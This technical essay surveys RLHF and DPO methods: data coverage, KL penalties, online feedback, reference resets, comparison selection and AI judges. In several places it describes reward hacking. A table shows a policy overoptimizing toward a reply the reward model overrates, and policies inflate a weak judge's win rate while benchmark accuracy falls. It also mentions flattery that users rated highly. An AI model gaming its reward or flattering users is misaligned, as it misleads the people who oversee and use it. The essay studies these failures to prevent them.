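A developer can test any proposed measure of coverage on fresh labels. The developer would collect replies from the new policy, use the measure to divide them into covered and uncovered groups, and ask people to compare replies within each group. If the measure works, the reward model should agree with people much more often in the covered group.

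This takes far fewer labels than training a reward model, because the developer only needs to estimate one accuracy for each group. Suppose the true accuracies are 75% and 58%, a gap close to the largest that Dai and colleagues found for token support. About 120 comparisons in each group would detect the difference four times out of five. If people agreed only 73% of the time, as InstructGPT's labellers did, the measured gap would shrink to about 12 points, and detecting it as reliably would take about 280 comparisons in each group.

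Such a test measures average accuracy, so it can easily miss rare but serious errors. If one in 200 comparisons in the covered group included a reply with reversed advice, a sample of 280 would contain only one or two such comparisons.

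## When is more feedback better than more caution?

More feedback is better than more caution when the old model rarely gives the best responses and people would recognise them if they saw them. Caution limits the damage from a misleading reward, but learning which unfamiliar responses are worth having requires new judgements, especially of the current model's responses. Caution is still the better choice when judgements wouldn't reveal the harm, as with the flattery that GPT-4o users rated highly.

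### What caution costs

Suppose a user can't log in to an account. The old model nearly always suggests resetting the password, but one reply in 100,000 suggests checking whether the account is locked, which would solve the problem. If labellers judge 10,000 of the old model's replies, there is about a 90% chance that the better reply won't be among them. In that case, a conservative update leaves its frequency at one in 100,000. Loosening the penalty for departing from the old model wouldn't reliably help, because the model would move towards whichever unjudged replies the reward model happened to score highly.

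Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, argue that the usual KL penalty is too conservative for writing replies to hotel reviews. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-70B-Chat on 1,200 TripAdvisor reviews, treating the hotel managers' replies as preferred and having GPT-4 write worse ones. Managers sometimes write poor replies, so a model that stays close to an imitation of them will keep some of their faults. Wang and Ge wanted to allow any reply that a manager might plausibly have written, even if managers seldom write it. They therefore added a term to the DPO objective:

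λ · E[log p(y|x)], with y drawn from the new policy,

where p is a separate model's estimate of how likely a manager would be to write y.

The main measure was similarity in meaning to the managers' real replies. The term raised this score from 0.177 to 0.209 on negative reviews and from 0.343 to 0.386 on positive ones. Three human raters also compared the full system's replies with GPT-4's. On negative reviews, they preferred the full system's replies in 71.8% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 7.2%. On positive reviews, the figures were 32.0% and 22.7%.

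The new term probably did not make the updates less cautious. The KL penalty stays in place, and the new term gives higher scores to more typical replies, so it also pulls the policy towards the data. In the paper's error bound, the error due to caution is (β + λ) times the coverage coefficient, so raising λ increases it just as raising β does. The term also rewards resemblance to managers' replies, which the main measure scores too, and the human raters didn't compare versions with and without the term.

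Supplying missing information made a larger difference on negative reviews. Managers often mention facts that aren't in the review, so a model that imitates them learns to invent such facts. Wang and Ge extracted these facts and added them to the training prompts. Without this step, the similarity score fell to 0.124, and the average number of invented facts per reply rose from 0.07 to 5.8 in a sample of 40 reviews.

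### New responses without new judgements

PPO usually gains no new information about what people prefer, because a reward model fitted to old judgements scores its responses. Many papers still call it an online method because it trains on fresh responses from the current model. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that fresh responses can help even without new judgements. The benefit was greatest when the reference policy seldom gave the best responses. When it already gave them often, supervised training on a fixed dataset could be enough.

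*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) explains one reason for the benefit. DPO can move probability to responses outside its data even when the rewards it learns for responses in the data are almost perfect. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B but never C, and DPO learns rewards for A and B that are each 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, the probability of each is then e^(−0.1), or about 0.905, times what it should be. The remaining 9.5% can go to C, which makes the KL divergence from the reference policy infinite. The DPO loss is unaffected because it depends only on the gap between the rewards for A and B, which is exactly right.

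Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs data covering every policy it might produce. They measure coverage by the largest ratio of a reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy. Keeping that ratio to at most 1,000 for every possible policy would require the reference policy to give every possible reply at least 0.1% of the time. Open-ended text can't meet this condition, since at most 1,000 replies could each have that probability.

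A method that samples from the current model would draw C and incur the KL penalty for it. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that limit. This weaker requirement can still be hard to meet. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats, the same limit that allowed the simulated teacher to fall silent.

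Song and colleagues also tested a version of DPO that adds a KL penalty measured on the current model's responses. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised a 2.8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. A 1.4-billion-parameter model improved from 42.2% to 46.4%. The method needs no extra labels because the penalty uses only the probabilities from the current and reference models.

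### How judging the current model improves coverage

New judgements can also correct the reward model. If it overrates a rare reply, training makes that reply more common, so labellers see it and can reject it. Training also makes good replies more common and so easier to find. Suppose the first round of judgements about failed logins teaches the model to look for the cause before proposing a fix. The advice about locked accounts might then rise from one reply in 100,000 to one in 500, and the next 10,000 replies would include it about 20 times.

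*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses this process for DPO. In each round, the current model writes pairs of responses, labellers compare them, and DPO updates the model, always using the original reference policy. Each update brings the model closer to the ideal policy, the reward-tilted policy for people's true rewards. The next responses cover that policy better, which makes the following update more accurate.

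The proof assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that a policy is determined by weights on known features. Let ε be the permitted error in those weights, R the largest possible distance between the reference policy's weights and the ideal ones, and C a feature-based measure of coverage that is larger when coverage is worse. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of comparisons needed is

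- with a fixed dataset from the reference policy: at least C/ε²;
- with new comparisons each round: the larger of R²/ε² and C · log(R/ε).

For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, learning from a fixed dataset takes a million comparisons, while collecting new ones during training takes about 39,000. But both methods need roughly C comparisons before they can learn reliably. If the first batch is too small to move the model in the right direction, later rounds may not improve coverage. Under a slightly stronger assumption about coverage, Kim and colleagues show that labels are most valuable in the first round, when coverage is worst, and in the last, when the aim is precision. The rounds between them can be smaller.

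In their experiments, a reward model provided the labels. On summaries, DPO with new comparisons improved over five rounds, while DPO with five passes through the first round's data got worse after the first pass. On general chat, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. Three passes over a fixed dataset raised the win rate from 32.0% to 41.3%. Three rounds of new comparisons instead raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4%, with no drop in average scores on general knowledge or school mathematics.

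These tests matched the amount of training but not the number of labels. Three rounds used three times as many comparisons as the fixed dataset, and after one round the new method was still behind. So the experiments show that continued labelling helps, but not how much better it is to use the same number of labels on the current model's responses.

### Moving in small steps

After several rounds, a developer has to decide whether the penalty should still measure distance from the original model. Keeping the original model as the reference limits the total change, but it can make the best responses harder to learn. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* explains how this happens in REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO.

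In its simplest form, REINFORCE changes each response's score (its log-probability before rescaling) in proportion to

π(y|x) · (reward of y − average reward).

A common reply that is better than average can gain probability faster than a rarer one that is even better. Suppose the best reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, a good reply has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 60%, and 10,000 equally likely bad replies with a reward of 0 share the remaining 23%. With very small updates and no penalty, the best reply's probability first falls to about 1.7%, while the average reward rises from 0.71 to 0.90. The best reply recovers only after that. At the low point, it takes about 58 samples on average to find the best reply, compared with 6 at the start.

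In the case Huang and colleagues construct, the decline is exponential. The original model again needs at most 6 samples on average, but before training gets within ε of the highest reward, it passes through a policy that needs about exp(1/√ε) samples, ignoring a constant in the exponent. A KL penalty towards the original model doesn't prevent this. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get this close to the highest reward, and a weak penalty counteracts the decline only after the best response has become extremely rare.

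Resetting the reference policy to the latest model after each update allows a strong penalty without limiting the total change. Every step is then small and easy to learn, and the steps add up. If each update reaches its exact optimum, t updates with a penalty weight of β give the policy

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(t · r(x, y)/β),

which is what a single update with a penalty weight of β/t would give. With β = 1 and a model that needs 6 samples, 18 exact updates bring the average reward within 0.1 of the maximum. When the updates are only approximately right, but accurate enough, 25 are sufficient. For most prompts, every model along the way gives the best responses at least half as often as the original did.

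These results assume that the rewards are correct. When the reward model is fitted to little data, its errors also add up with each reset. Suppose the old model splits nearly all its probability evenly between replies A and B, and gives C one time in a million. The true rewards are 1 for A and 0 for B and C, but the reward model was trained on no examples of C and scores it 2. The table shows the effect of repeated updates with β = 1, resetting the reference each time. The probability of A is also the true average reward, because A has a reward of 1 and the others have 0.

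| Updates | Probability of A | Probability of C | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.0004% | 0.73 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.03% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 95.8% | 4.2% | 1.04 |
| 15 | 13.3% | 86.7% | 1.87 |

The first few resets help, but later ones cause overoptimization. Keeping the original reference with β = 1 would have stopped the policy at the second row. Each reset therefore removes a safeguard unless new judgements replace it. After ten updates, 1,000 new responses would include C about 42 times, so labellers could correct C's score before C dominated the policy's output.

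Kim and colleagues advise against resetting the reference even when the rewards are correct, because with repeated resets the policy eventually gives only the highest-scoring response to each prompt. In their chat experiment, a method that reset the reference each round reached a win rate of 43.8% in the third round, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. When they corrected the reward for the change already made in earlier rounds, the win rate kept rising and reached 44.1%.

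The disagreement is partly about goals. Huang and colleagues want the highest average reward, while Kim and colleagues want a policy that keeps some of the original model's variety. Huang and colleagues also warn that DPO with new comparisons and a fixed reference can lose good responses in the same way. Kim and colleagues' proof rules this out by requiring a minimum number of comparisons per round, but that number can be enormous when β is small.

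### Which comparisons to ask for

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the most favourable evidence on reducing the number of preference labels needed. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts about writing, coding, science and other subjects. Their method updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, and uses estimates of the reward model's uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched training on a fixed set of 200,000.

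The method's penalty measures distance from a moving average of recent models, so the reference resets gradually. With earlier online methods, performance collapsed after enough batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number to the training signal for every response, which makes the policy slightly more likely to produce that response again.

The tenfold saving comes from all these changes together, so it doesn't measure the value of choosing comparisons. A larger reward model trained on human feedback also replaced people in both labelling the comparisons and evaluating the final results. The paper's thousandfold saving at a million comparisons is an extrapolation.

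In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether the choice of comparisons matters. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on new comparisons each round, chosen either at random or by a rule. The rule first selected prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

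The rule did help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When it was trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with one AI judge and 12.4 with another. The losses varied widely because some runs collapsed. With selected pairs, the average changed by less than half a point with either judge. The difference between random and selected pairs was much smaller for two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

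The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because Asghari and colleagues compared a complete online method with a fixed dataset, whereas Oh and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairs within online training. The selection rules also differ. A large gap in implied reward means that the model already strongly favours one response, so asking about that pair may reveal little. With a small budget, it is safer to judge the current model's responses and start with random pairs. A more elaborate rule is justified only if it beats random choice on the developer's own task.

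### Using AI judgements to stretch the budget

AI judges make it affordable to label data in every round. According to *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026), Lee and colleagues found in 2023 that models trained with AI feedback were about as well aligned as those trained with human feedback. That average result doesn't show that an AI judge will stay reliable as the policy changes.

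When Oh and colleagues used a small, weak judge for harmlessness, the trained models often won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions, according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges gave lower win rates and generally smaller losses in accuracy. A rising win rate from the judge used in training is therefore poor evidence that a model has improved.

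Labelling new responses in every round doesn't correct a judge's consistent errors. Kim and colleagues note that the policy learns the preferences of whoever provides the labels. Better coverage therefore only helps the policy learn those errors more accurately.

A developer who can collect only a few human judgements can let an AI judge label most comparisons and have people check a random sample from each round. With 500 human judgements spread over five rounds, the developer could estimate the rate of agreement between people and the judge to within about 8 percentage points in each round, if the true rate is near 75%. A large drop in agreement would be a reason to stop training or collect more human labels. But the check would miss any fault that people and the AI judge both like, such as flattery.
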